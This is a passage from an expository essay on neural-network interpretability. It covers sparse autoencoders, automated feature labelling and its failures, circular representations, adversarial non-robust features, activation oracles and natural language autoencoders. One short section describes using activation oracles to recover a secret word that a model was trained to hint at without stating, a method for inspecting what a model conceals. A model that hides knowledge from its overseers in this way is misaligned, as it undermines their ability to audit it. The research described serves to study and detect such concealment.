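A study of another chess network, Leela Chess Zero, supports the first explanation. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) found that the information that matters most for a decision gradually converges on the squares a piece moves from and to. Even near the end of the network, they could name some of what they found, including the target square of the chosen move and squares where a queen or rook could give check. They listed only what they could interpret, so the same layers may also contain machine-specific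 concepts.

Deeper computation can also involve concepts that humans have named. In *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, Litman (2026) studied a network that imitates human players and has an adjustable skill setting. Raising the setting from 700, a weak player's rating, to 2500 increased the average depth of the relevant computation for every type of move he tested. The largest shift, 0.88 layers out of eight, was for knight forks, a tactic most beginners learn by name, in which a knight attacks the king and queen at once.

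## Do methods that find features without labels still depend on human names?

A probe can find only the concepts that its labels describe. A sparse autoencoder learns from unlabelled activations, so it could in principle find a concept that nobody has listed. But its output is a long list of numbered directions, and researchers usually need words for them before they can do much with them. A person, or more often a language model, supplies those words, so this step still depends on human concepts.

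### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

The motivation for these methods is superposition, the hypothesis that networks represent more concepts than they have units. A layer with 1,000 units can have only 1,000 directions at right angles to one another. If it represents 10,000 concepts, their directions must overlap, so a high value along one also changes the values along others. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, explain that researchers call this overlap interference and usually treat it as a drawback of the extra capacity. The interference does little harm if only a few concepts occur in any one input. Researchers hope that a list with more directions than units will separate the concepts that the units mix together.

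For an activation h, a sparse autoencoder first calculates a value for every entry in its list and then rebuilds the activation from those values:

z = f(W·h + b)

ĥ = D·z

Training sets the numbers in W, b and D. The function f turns most of the values in z into zeros, and each column of D is one feature's direction, with length 1. In the original version, training minimises

loss = |h − ĥ|² + λ × (z₁ + z₂ + …)

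The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty on the sum of the values. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could copy its input (Grindrod 2026, *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*). Many newer versions drop the penalty and instead keep only a fixed number of the largest values.

The bird classifier illustrates the penalty's effect if we ignore unit C and assume the list has three entries, one along unit A, one along unit B, and one along an equal mixture of the two. To rebuild the heron's activation of (4, 4) exactly, the autoencoder can use the entries for A and B with values of 4 each, a total of 8, or the mixture alone with a value of √(4² + 4²) ≈ 5.7. The mixture has a smaller penalty, so the heron activates a feature that doesn't correspond to any single unit.

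The photograph of pliers in a thorn bush has an activation of (5, 5), and the mixture again rebuilds it with the smallest total feature value, 7.1 instead of 10. This is faithful to the classifier, which also treats the two photographs alike. But the feature isn't a beak feature, and nothing in the loss would push it to become one.

The loss has no term for whether a person can understand the result. Two lists that rebuild the activations equally well and have the same total have the same loss, even if only one is readable. The list also isn't unique. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) note in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* that autoencoders trained on identical data learn different features when their random starting points differ.

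### How a language model labels a feature

One layer can have tens of thousands of features, far too many for people to label by hand. Researchers automate the work in four steps:

1. They run a large collection of text through the network and collect the passages where the feature is most active.
2. They show these passages to a language model, with the activations marked, and ask it for a short label.
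3. They give the label and some further passages to a model that can't see the activations, and it predicts how active the feature is on each token (a word or piece of a word).
4. They compare the predictions with the real activations. The usual score is the correlation between the two, which is 1 for a perfect match and around 0 for guesses unrelated to the truth.

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) introduced this procedure for single neurons, before sparse autoencoders became popular. They had GPT-4 label all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. OpenAI, where they worked, reported that over 1,000 labels scored at least 0.8 but that the vast majority scored poorly. It called most of the well-labeled neurons "not very interesting" and found that GPT-4's labels were worse than people's.

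OpenAI also suggested that a label might fail because the unit represents a concept that humans don't understand or have no word for. A label could also score low because the unit mixes several ordinary concepts or because the labeller missed the pattern, and the score alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

### A label that fits only the strongest activations

A high score can be misleading too. Suppose a language model labels a feature "coffee" after reading the passages where it is most active. In a collection of 10,000 passages, the full picture is this:

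| Feature's activation | Passages about coffee | Other passages |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 20 | 0 |
| Medium | 30 | 20 |
| Weak | 10 | 70 |
| None | 20 | 9,830 |

Every strong activation fits the label. Treat the label as a prediction that the feature is active on passages about coffee and on no others. Precision is the share of the passages that fit the label on which the feature is active, and recall is the share of the feature's active passages that fit the label:

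precision = (20 + 30 + 10) / 80 = 0.75

recall = (20 + 30 + 10) / 150 = 0.40

So the label misses 60% of the passages where the feature is active, but the score might not reflect this. Bills and colleagues tested labels on five passages with the highest activations and five random ones. In the example, the label is wrong about 110 of the 10,000 passages, so it makes no mistakes on five random passages about 95% of the time (0.989⁵ ≈ 0.95).

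Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested 300 of the roughly 1,700 labels that had scored at least 0.8. They used sentences written to fit each label and text that activated the labelled unit. Average precision was 0.64 and average recall 0.50. A unit labelled "days of the week" was active for Wednesday but not for Thursday, and was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Among the labels tested, those with higher scores were not more accurate (the correlation was −0.1).

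Huang and colleagues also swapped units' values between inputs and found little or no evidence that the network's answers changed as the labels implied. They tested single units, and one would expect features to do better.

### What current scores measure

Labellers now use more than the strongest examples. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a language model labels each feature using up to ten of the passages that activate it most strongly, plus five from each quarter of its activation range. A different language model then tests the label. To make the test harder, some passages activate a feature with a similar direction but not the labelled one.

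Researchers also use tests that take less computation than predicting every activation. In detection, a language model is given the label and predicts which passages activate the feature. In fuzzing, it is given passages with some tokens marked and classifies the marked tokens as fitting the label or not. When van der Ben and colleagues labelled features from a small language model, Pythia-160M, the average correlation was between 0.57 and 0.71, depending on the text. Detection scores were between 0.66 and 0.69, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

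The averages were fairly stable, but the scores of individual features were not. The random choice of passages accounted for 59% of the variation in the correlation scores, while the design of the autoencoder accounted for less than 7%. The ten highest-scoring features in one draw did not reliably overlap with the ten highest in another, so a researcher who selects the best-labelled features for study is choosing partly by luck.

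A more basic problem with fuzzing is that a scorer can do well without reading the label. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examines fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, a public website for features and their labels. The software behind the tests marked an average of 1.9 tokens in passages where the feature was active and 3.6 in passages where it wasn't. Chen wrote a rule that only counted the marks. When given the number of marks in the inactive passages, the rule was right 96.9% of the time, compared with 83.8% for language models that had read the labels. A version that used only the marks scored 90.2% on new features, compared with 84.4% for the language models.

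The language models probably did not rely on the marks, since the accuracy of the one Chen retested barely changed when the marks no longer revealed the answer. But a score of 84% seems much less impressive when a rule that doesn't use the label can score higher.

### Readable features from a random network

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a more damaging test in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They took the Pythia models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and are transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers of a similar size, trained sparse autoencoders on the original and randomised networks, then labelled and scored 100 features from each autoencoder.

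The randomised networks had fuzzing scores surprisingly close to those of the trained ones, especially among the larger models. The test could still give a low score. When Heap and colleagues replaced each token in the trained network's input with fresh random noise, so that no word was represented the same way twice, the labels scored little better than chance.

A random network can have readable features because its input is already organised. Each token enters the network as its own list of numbers, and random weights scramble that list in the same way every time. An autoencoder can therefore find a direction for one particular word even though the network has learned nothing. In one randomised network, the three passages that most strongly activated a feature contained "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". The passages shared only the string "Stark", but the labeller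 described the feature as nouns for people or entities with authority over something.

The random networks can't solve any task, so their features don't count as concepts, yet the labels for those features score well. A good score shows that someone can use a label to predict roughly where a feature is active. It is weak evidence that training produced the feature, and no evidence that the network uses it.

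Heap and colleagues don't conclude that the features of trained networks are worthless. In the randomised networks, features mostly responded to one or a few tokens, and those that responded to many different tokens tended to have poor labels. In the trained network, some features responded to many tokens and still matched their labels well. A high score for such a feature is better evidence that the network learned something, but averaging over all the features hides this difference.

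The problem also occurs with trained networks. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that autoencoders with some of their parts frozen at random values scored about as well on interpretability as fully trained ones.

### When the coffee feature responds to coffins

In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) looked at individual features instead of averages. They used published autoencoders for Llama 3.1, with about 32,000 features for each of the model's 32 layers. The language model o4-mini wrote the feature labels.

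Some labels described their features well. A feature in layer 18 labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" was active on passages about coffee in English, German and Japanese. When the researchers amplified it, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita.

A feature in layer 29 labelled "references to coffee" was also active on "coffin". When the researchers suppressed it and gave the model a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote about a casket without using the word "coffin". The feature apparently represents the letters "coff" rather than coffee. Another feature, supposedly about Morocco, was active on "morsel" and "morals".

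These are failures of the label and not necessarily of the feature, which behaved consistently in both tests. They also aren't evidence of a machine-specific concept, because "begins with coff" is a human concept. The labeller gave a more interesting one that happened to fit its examples.

The labels also didn't reliably distinguish similar features. Layer 18 had five features about coffee, whose labels mentioned things such as cafés, wine or cultural significance. Ronge and colleagues wrote ten words or phrases to suit each label. The matching feature was the most active of the five on only two lists, and random matching would give one on average. A feature labelled as being about climate change was active on 96.7% of tokens, so its label can't describe what it usually responds to.

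Ronge and colleagues chose their examples by hand and don't estimate how many labels are wrong. Their results show that nobody should rely on a label without checking it, but not that most labels are wrong.

### What a feature does when it is active

Even an accurate label of this kind describes only when a feature is active. OpenAI gave the example of a unit that responds to full stops. The label "full stops" would fit whether the unit was preparing the network to capitalize the next word or counting sentences.

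Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, work out a feature's effects from the network's weights, without using passages of text or a labelling model. In its last step, a language model multiplies its activation by a table to score how likely each token is to come next. Liu and Deng multiply a feature's direction by the same table to find which tokens the feature promotes. For one feature in Gemma-2-9B, these included "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled".

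Liu and Deng counted a feature as semantic if the ten tokens it promoted most were similar in spelling and had similar representations in the network, and if its effect was concentrated on a few tokens. On average, 24.0% of the features in each layer of Gemma-2-2B passed, and 25.6% in Gemma-2-9B. These percentages depend on their cut-offs, which they based on the median feature in one layer. The spelling test could also exclude a feature that is easy to name, such as one that promotes "Nile", "Danube" and "Amazon".

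Many features instead affected attention, the process by which transformers move information between positions in a text. They influenced which positions a given position draws information from, or how much attention it receives from later positions. To check this, Liu and Deng deleted features one at a time. Across sets of tests, deleting a feature that seemed to control where a position draws information from changed the relevant attention by a median of 43 to 2,161 times as much as deleting a comparable feature. For features that seemed to attract attention, the median was 9 to 37 times.

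This analysis still relies on human names, though less than labelling does. The test for semantic features uses tokens, which are mostly pieces of human words. The attention test would work on a feature that nobody could name. It would show which other features that one interacts with, but not what any of them is about.

### Where the process favours nameable features

These methods begin selecting for nameable results in the training loss. Costa and Tolooshams place sparse autoencoders in a line of work that treats sparsity as an "interpretability prior", an assumption built in because short descriptions are easier to understand. This assumption may suit many concepts, but Heap and colleagues point out that a useful concept need not be rare. In chess, for example, knight forks may come up often. An autoencoder that can use only a few entries at a time may split or miss a concept that is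 active in most positions.

The choice of passages also limits what a label can capture. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a feature that is active on "Tom" only after "Hello". If every "Tom" in the collection follows "Hello", the labeller will probably just write "Tom", and the label will get a perfect score because the test passages also have no "Tom" without "Hello" before it.

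Then the labeller has to put the pattern into words. The instructions in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* ask for a single sentence, with a limit of 120 tokens. The labeller is a language model that learned its vocabulary from human writing, so it will tend to describe a machine-specific concept with the nearest familiar phrase, just as it used "coffee" for "coff".

Some researchers also discard features that look incoherent. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), a method for generating explanations of features, prompts a language model to reject any feature whose strongest activations mix unrelated meanings. This is a sensible way to remove bad features, but it depends on the language model's ability to tell which meanings are related. A concept that groups things in a way no human does would look like a mixture of unrelated meanings.

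Researchers also choose which features to study. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines a model that predicts protein structures. An early comparison found no difference between stable and unstable features, because both groups came from a range of frequently active features, almost none of which were clearly interpretable. The researchers then reasonably sampled less active features, but the share they found to be interpretable applies only to features in that less active range.

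Ronge and colleagues complain that publications tend to show the most interpretable features without making clear what proportion are less interpretable. OpenAI avoided this in 2023 by releasing the labels and scores for every neuron, including those that scored poorly.

Small preferences at each stage can add up to a large distortion. Suppose 30% of 10,000 features have no good human name. If 60% of the nameable features pass all the filters and only 5% of the others do, the published list will contain 4,200 nameable features and 150 others. A reader would conclude that about 3% of the features are hard to name.

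### Can researchers treat labels as hypotheses?

The usual defence is that a label is only a first guess. Ronge and colleagues report that Anthropic, whose work they tested, has suggested treating automatic labels as hypotheses. On this view, it doesn't matter much that the labeller starts from familiar ideas, as long as somebody tests the label and changes it when it fails. OpenAI did this by asking GPT-4 to think of possible counterexamples to a label and then revise the label based on how the unit responded to them, which raised the labels' scores.

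There is good evidence that labels contain real information. Chen removed the most obvious shortcuts by cutting passages at random points, so that a feature's strongest activation could fall anywhere. Across 49 features, predictions from the real labels correlated with the activations at 0.331 on average, compared with 0.013 when Chen shuffled the labels among the features. A correlation of 0.331 leaves a lot unexplained, but a bad labelling process would not have produced that gap. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* also reports, from an informal check, that about half of the labels tested were almost perfect.

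The defence works well for the label "coffee", because anyone who tries the word "coffin" will see the mistake and can easily correct the label to "words beginning with coff". It works less well for the feature that needs "Hello" before "Tom", because somebody has to think of testing "Tom" on its own. If a feature represents a machine-specific concept, testing can show that each label is wrong without supplying a better one. The labeller can only replace one human phrase with another, perhaps adding exceptions until the label is too long to be useful.

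## What are the features that nobody can name?

When every label for a feature fails, several ordinary explanations are usually more likely than the network having a concept that humans lack. Researchers can test most of these explanations.

### Artefacts, mixtures and fragments

A feature may come from the autoencoder and not from the network. One check is to train a few more autoencoders from different random starting points and see whether the feature reappears. But a later run may miss a real feature. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports much better consistency between runs, but describes it as "still far from perfect". A feature that reappears every time could still be an artefact, since every run uses the same kind of penalty and favours the same kind of solution.

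*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that failing to find a clean feature doesn't prove that the network lacks a meaningful variable, because the researcher may have chosen the wrong layer, list length, sparsity penalty or dataset.

A feature may also mix several concepts. This is probably true of the GPT-2 unit that was active for Wednesday and in a sentence about Philadelphia, but not for Thursday. To test this, a researcher can train an autoencoder with a longer list of features and see whether the mixture separates into features that people can name. *CE-Bench* (2025) compared lists of roughly 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 features at one layer of Gemma-2-2B, and the longer lists scored higher on an automatic measure of interpretability. We would expect this if short lists force unrelated concepts to share a feature.

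Longer lists cause the opposite problem by splitting one concept among several features. The five coffee features that Ronge and colleagues found in a single layer may be an example. A fragment can be hard to name because its boundaries depend on the other fragments. In a related failure called absorption, a specific feature takes over some of a general feature's cases. For example, a feature for words beginning with S might not be active on "snake" because a snake feature already covers it, and "words beginning with S, except snake and a few dozen others" is a poor label. Costa and Tolooshams cite theoretical work that derives both splitting and absorption from the sparsity penalty, so better training won't necessarily remove them.

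When a concept is split across several features, those features tend to have similar directions. A researcher who suspects splitting can therefore group features by direction and try to name the group.

### A circle cut into pieces

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) grouped features this way for two language models, GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and plotted the results. In both models, the plot for one group showed the days of the week in order around a circle, and the plot for another showed the months in the same way. GPT-2 also had a circle for the years of the twentieth century.

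A position on a circle takes two numbers to describe. If the seven days are equally spaced and Monday is at 0°, their coordinates are:

| Day | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Tuesday | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| Thursday | −0.90 | 0.43 |
| Friday | −0.90 | −0.43 |
| Saturday | −0.22 | −0.97 |
| Sunday | 0.62 | −0.78 |

By itself, the first coordinate is highest for Monday, fairly high for Tuesday and Sunday, and lowest for Thursday and Friday. No English word describes that pattern, but the two coordinates together give the day of the week.

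Engels and colleagues call a structure reducible if, after some rotation and shift of the axes, it splits into two parts that are statistically independent or are never active together. Latitude and longitude are roughly independent, so a researcher can study them separately. The two coordinates of a point on a circle can't be separated this way, because knowing one leaves at most two possible values for the other, however the axes are turned.

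A sparse autoencoder won't normally learn the circle's two coordinates, because it would then need two active entries to represent most days. The sparsity penalty favours using one entry at a time, so the autoencoder learns many directions around the circle. Each direction represents a fragment of the circle, and the circle is the simplest description of all of them together.

Intervention experiments showed that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B also use the circles in calculations such as finding the day two days after Monday.

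More recent evidence suggests that the weekday circle does not represent continuous time. Engels and colleagues had concluded that it does, so a point between Monday and Tuesday might represent Monday evening. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) moved an activation in Llama-3.1-8B around the circle in equal steps at an early layer. The model's output changed little near each day and quickly between days. They then gave the model sentences that combined a clock time with a day, and found that 99.8% of the variation between hours lay outside the plane of the circle. Clock times moved the activation around the circle by at most 6.3°, about as far as phrases like "very rainy" did, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Activations from ordinary web text also clustered at the seven days and left the gaps empty.

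Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle. If a researcher draws a smooth curve through those states, the points between them may not represent anything that can be named.

### Quantities that appear nowhere in the text

Some features are hard to label because they represent a step in a calculation. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens, not letters, so its input doesn't include the length of a line. It adds up the lengths of the tokens and represents the running count as a position on a curve, which sparse features divide into pieces. Attention then transforms this curve to estimate the distance to the edge of the line, and the model uses the estimate to determine whether to start a new one.

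A feature for "about twelve characters left" could be active on any word in any kind of text, so a labeller looking for a shared topic would probably find none, even though anyone who has run out of room on a postcard knows the concept. A researcher can identify such a feature by keeping the words the same and changing the line width, which should change the feature's activation but not that of a topic feature. Gurnee and colleagues confirmed their account with interventions and found character sequences that disrupt the model's counting, much as visual illusions mislead people.

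### An odd pattern that turned out to be trigonometry

Researchers sometimes can name a feature only after they have worked out the whole calculation. The best-known case is modular addition, the arithmetic of clocks, where 8 + 7 = 3 on a 12-hour clock. Engels and colleagues write that small networks trained only on such sums represent the numbers on circles if they generalise well, and that Neel Nanda and others showed in 2023 how a network uses the circles to add.

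The method turns each number into an angle. On a 12-hour clock each hour is 30°, so 8 becomes 240° and 7 becomes 210°. Adding the numbers means adding the angles, and a network that has the sine and cosine of each can do this with two school formulas:

cos(a + b) = cos a × cos b − sin a × sin b

sin(a + b) = sin a × cos b + cos a × sin b

For 8 + 7, the first gives (−0.5)(−0.87) − (−0.87)(−0.5) = 0, and the second gives (−0.87)(−0.87) + (−0.5)(−0.5) ≈ 1. The angle with a cosine of 0 and a sine of 1 is 90°, which is 3 o'clock.

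The inside of such a network looks very strange until someone thinks of trigonometry. Suppose it uses steps of 150° instead of 30°, which works equally well. A unit that represents the cosine is then most active for 0, followed by 5 and 7, then 2 and 10. Those numbers have nothing obvious in common, so a researcher could easily mistake the unit for a mixture or an alien concept of number. Once researchers know the formula, they can predict the unit's activation for all the other numbers and check the prediction.

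Modular addition is an unusually favourable case because the networks were small and did nothing else, and the researchers knew the right answers. Researchers studying a large language model have far fewer clues about which branch of mathematics to try. Even when they recognise a shape, they may not know how the network calculates. Other researchers found that some networks use the same circles for a different method, which they called the "pizza" algorithm. Gupta and colleagues cite evidence that a model can represent a cycle as a circle without using the circle in its computation.

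### Patterns people cannot see

In all these cases, someone who knew what the feature represented could easily have understood it. The case that networks use patterns people cannot perceive comes mostly from image classifiers and adversarial examples, which are inputs with changes too small for people to notice that make a network give the wrong answer. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argued that these changes alter real patterns that help to predict the right answer, whereas many researchers had thought of the errors as glitches.

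They call a pattern useful if it goes with the correct class on average, and robust if it still does so after the worst possible small change to the picture. For two classes, let y be 1 for a dog and −1 for a cat, and let f(x) be the strength of the pattern in picture x:

useful: average of y × f(x) > 0

robust: average of the lowest y × f(x + δ) over all small changes δ > 0

A feature can be useful for classifying images without being robust. Suppose "furriness" averages 2 for dogs and −2 for cats, while a faint texture averages 0.3 and −0.3. If an invisible change to an average dog image can lower either value by 0.5, furriness falls to 1.5 and still indicates a dog, but the texture falls to −0.2 and indicates a cat.

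Ilyas and colleagues tested whether such patterns are enough to learn from:

1. They trained an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes.
2. For each training picture they picked a new class, then changed the picture very slightly until the classifier chose that class. A dog still looked like a dog.
3. They replaced the picture's label with the new class, so that to a person nearly the whole collection appeared mislabelled.
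4. They trained a new network on this collection and tested it on unaltered pictures with the correct labels.

They chose the new class at random in one version and by a fixed rule in the other, where all the dogs, for example, received the same wrong label. They repeated the experiment on a restricted version of ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs.

| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on restricted ImageNet |
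|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, new labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10. The fixed rule gave the lowest accuracy but the most convincing result, because if the new network had learned from what people can see, it would have applied the same wrong rule to the test pictures and got almost all of them wrong. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that in the random version, a small part of the accuracy could have come from visible content.

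They conclude that explanations can't be both meaningful to humans and faithful to the network as long as the network relies on these patterns. This is right about explanations that point to something in the picture and rely on people recognising it, but it is less clear that it applies to every explanation. People can't see ultraviolet light, but they have a concept of it and can measure it with instruments. Similarly, people may be able to describe a pattern they can't perceive.

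### Lens flares or plumage?

In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner (2020) accepts that the patterns are predictive but asks whether they are real properties of the things in the pictures. A lens flare predicts where the light was in a scene, but it is a product of the camera, not an object in the scene. But many birds have an extra type of colour receptor and can see real markings on plumage that looks uniformly dull to most people. A pattern that only networks detect could be like the flare or like the markings.

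Buckner suggests three ways to tell whether a pattern is an artefact. Researchers can trace which design choices produce it, check whether very different methods also find it, and test whether it helps them control the thing they are studying. To illustrate the third test, networks that predict how proteins fold may rely on patterns that people can't interpret, spread along the whole molecule. If chemists could use such a pattern to produce a particular fold, it would be hard to dismiss as an artefact. Buckner adds that what counts as an artefact depends on one's purpose. A film director, for example, may want lens flares in a shot.

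Adversarial changes made for one network often fool others with different designs, so the patterns are not quirks of a single network. But in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) found that the patterns lose much of their value under other kinds of training, such as filling in hidden parts of a picture. For each kind, they divided the accuracy from the patterns alone by the accuracy from ordinary pictures. The lowest ratio on CIFAR-10 was 0.307 for imperceptible patterns, compared with 0.791 for visible ones. They conclude that the imperceptible patterns are shortcuts specific to one way of training.

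That conclusion is too strong if we are asking about concepts. A concept has to help with some task, but not with every task. Li and colleagues also extracted the patterns from classifiers, which favors classification over the other kinds of training. Still, their result makes it less likely that the patterns reflect something fundamental about dogs or cats.

The original finding extends beyond everyday photographs. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the relabelling experiment on five collections of medical images in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, and got above-chance results on all five. On tissue slides, the new network was 59.2% accurate, compared with 11% for guessing. But when they tested the new networks on images with added noise, blurring or altered contrast, accuracy was only slightly above chance for every collection except one of chest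 X-rays. This is what we'd expect if the patterns came from how the images were made, like a lens flare. But blurring would also destroy a fine texture that was really in the tissue, so the result doesn't decide between Buckner's two possibilities.

Not every adversarial example reveals a useful pattern. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes those that do from "adversarial bugs", which exploit errors in the network's boundary between classes. Ilyas and colleagues had allowed for the possibility of such bugs. Costa and Tolooshams mention that adversarial examples may also arise from overlap between concepts that share units. A researcher who finds that an invisible change alters a feature therefore still has to show that the change contains a pattern that helps classify new pictures, for instance with the relabelling experiment.

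### What would be left?

If the other explanations fail, the remaining one is that the feature is a machine-specific concept. The best-known candidates are the chess concepts that Schut and colleagues found in AlphaZero before any grandmaster had learned them. A good candidate should reappear when the researcher repeats the search, and it should still be hard to describe after she combines it with similar features or divides it further. It should also sort new cases consistently, and changing it should change the network's answers predictably.

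Even then, the argument works by ruling out familiar explanations, and the trigonometry case shows that one can be found late. A feature could also fall between a human concept and a new one. Freiesleben describes the philosopher Florian Boge's idea of a "functional concept proxy", which functions as a concept in certain contexts without capturing its meaning or its relations to other concepts. A bird classifier might use a plumage texture in place of "bird" and classify birds accurately, but fail on a plucked chicken. The texture would have no good name of its own, but it would be a poor substitute for a concept we already have rather than a new concept.

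### What the autoencoder leaves out

Some of what a network represents never becomes a feature, because the autoencoder's copy of the activation is imperfect. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied this reconstruction error, h − ĥ, in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*. They looked for a fixed matrix B that brings B·h as close as possible to the error. Depending on the autoencoder, B·h accounted for between 15% and 72% of the variation in the errors. This suggests that the autoencoder systematically misses certain directions, some of which a longer list of features could learn. The remainder, error − B·h, is more troublesome because, in the middle layers of two Gemma 2 models, it stayed roughly constant as the lists grew, provided that the number of active features stayed about the same.

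Engels and colleagues trained new autoencoders on the two parts separately. The one trained on the remainder did modestly worse. It copied its target less well, and the labels for its features were about five percentage points less accurate. But the remainder is not just noise, because adding it back to the copy restored some of the language model's lost performance, roughly in proportion to its size.

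The remainder could contain curved structures, concepts that are active most of the time, or concepts that no human has. Part of it also reflects the autoencoder's mistakes, since it is what is left after subtracting the autoencoder's copy from the original. Nobody will label its contents, because the autoencoder has no features for them.

### How many features lack a name?

There is no settled figure for the share of features without a good label, because the result depends heavily on the test. One option is an intruder test, which *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) applies to four layers of a small language model. A scorer sees several passages that activate a feature and one that doesn't, and has to find the odd one out. The test doesn't need a label, so it can identify features whose pattern is recognisable but hard to put into words.

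*Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* reports that 61 of 141 features sampled from a protein model, or 43%, did significantly better than chance on such a test. With the typical 42 trials, a feature needs only 14 correct answers to pass, and guessing would give about eight. The researchers preferred a stricter standard that would require 21.

There is little evidence on layers and model size. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found in a preliminary comparison that features from larger models were better at identifying properties of text, but only on text similar to the autoencoder's training data. Liu and Deng found that the share of features that promote a coherent set of words was almost the same in the two Gemma-2 models they tested, although one is much larger than the other.

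A better figure would still not measure how many machine-specific concepts a network has, because a network does not have a fixed number of features. Engels and colleagues note that longer lists contain both new features and finer divisions of old ones. If an autoencoder learns 90 features with good labels and splits the weekday circle into ten pieces that nobody can label, 10% of its features have no name, even though the network has no concept that humans lack.

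The figure can also be too low. A labeller may give a machine-specific concept a familiar name that passes the test, and the count leaves out any such concept in the part of the network's activations that the autoencoder fails to reproduce. So the percentage of features without a good label, whether it is 0% or 40%, doesn't show whether a network has many machine-specific concepts or none.

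## Can a network's internal states be translated into English?

Some methods use a language model to describe a whole activation in sentences, instead of breaking it into features and naming each one. Sentences can describe things that have no single word, such as having about twelve characters left on a line, so they may work where a short label fails.

### Earlier ways of turning activations into text

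The logit lens applies a language model's final step to an activation from an earlier layer, skipping the layers in between, and lists the tokens that come out as most likely. It needs no training, but it provides only a list of tokens.

Activation oracles give fuller answers. They are language models that take an activation as part of their input and answer questions about it, such as "What language is this text in?" Researchers train them on questions with known answers. Anthropic tried one on a model that had learned to give hints about a secret word without stating it, as in the game Taboo, and the oracle recovered the word. *Activation Oracles* reports more generally that oracles can recover information that a model learned in training and that isn't in the input text.

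*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that the public oracles for Qwen3, an open language model, often gave answers too vague to be wrong, and confidently made up details when asked for specifics. The oracles could have produced many of their apparent successes simply by guessing the words near the activation and paraphrasing them.

Someone also has to know the answers to the questions used to train an oracle, and then think of the right question to ask it. Nobody could do either for a machine-specific concept.

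### How a natural language autoencoder works

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found a way to train without known answers. Their natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two modified copies of the language model under study. The verbalizer turns an activation into text, and the reconstructor turns the text back into an activation. Each training step works as follows:

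1. Run some text through the original model and record the activation h at one layer for one token.
2. Insert h into the verbalizer's prompt where a token would normally go. The verbalizer writes a description z, usually a few short paragraphs.
3. Give z to the reconstructor, which never sees h. It outputs a reconstructed activation, ĥ.
4. Adjust the reconstructor to bring ĥ closer to h, and adjust the verbalizer to make descriptions with smaller errors more likely.

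The loss is the average squared distance between the two activations:

loss = average of |h − ĥ|²

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which is the r² used to score probes, applied to whole activations. With h̄ as the average activation,

FVE = 1 − loss / (average of |h − h̄|²)

Suppose there are only two activations, each with two numbers and a length of 1.

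| Text | h | ĥ | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A recipe | (1, 0) | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.2² + 0.6² = 0.40 |
| A court ruling | (−1, 0) | (−0.96, 0.28) | 0.04² + 0.28² = 0.08 |

The loss is (0.40 + 0.08)/2 = 0.24. The average activation is (0, 0), so always guessing that average gives an error of 1, and the FVE is 1 − 0.24/1 = 0.76.

### What keeps the output readable

Nothing in this loss requires the description to be true, or even to be English. Two design choices keep it readable.

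The first is a warm start, for which Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and wrote short summaries of what a language model would have to be "thinking about" to predict the next token. The verbalizer learned to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learned to reconstruct the activations from the summaries. This training gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4 before the main training began. In early experiments without a warm start, some verbalizers came to write garbled text even as the FVE rose.

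The second is a penalty for drifting away from the warm-start style. Leaving aside a logarithmic rescaling of the error, the verbalizer's reward for a description is roughly

reward = −|h − ĥ|² − β × log(p / p₀)

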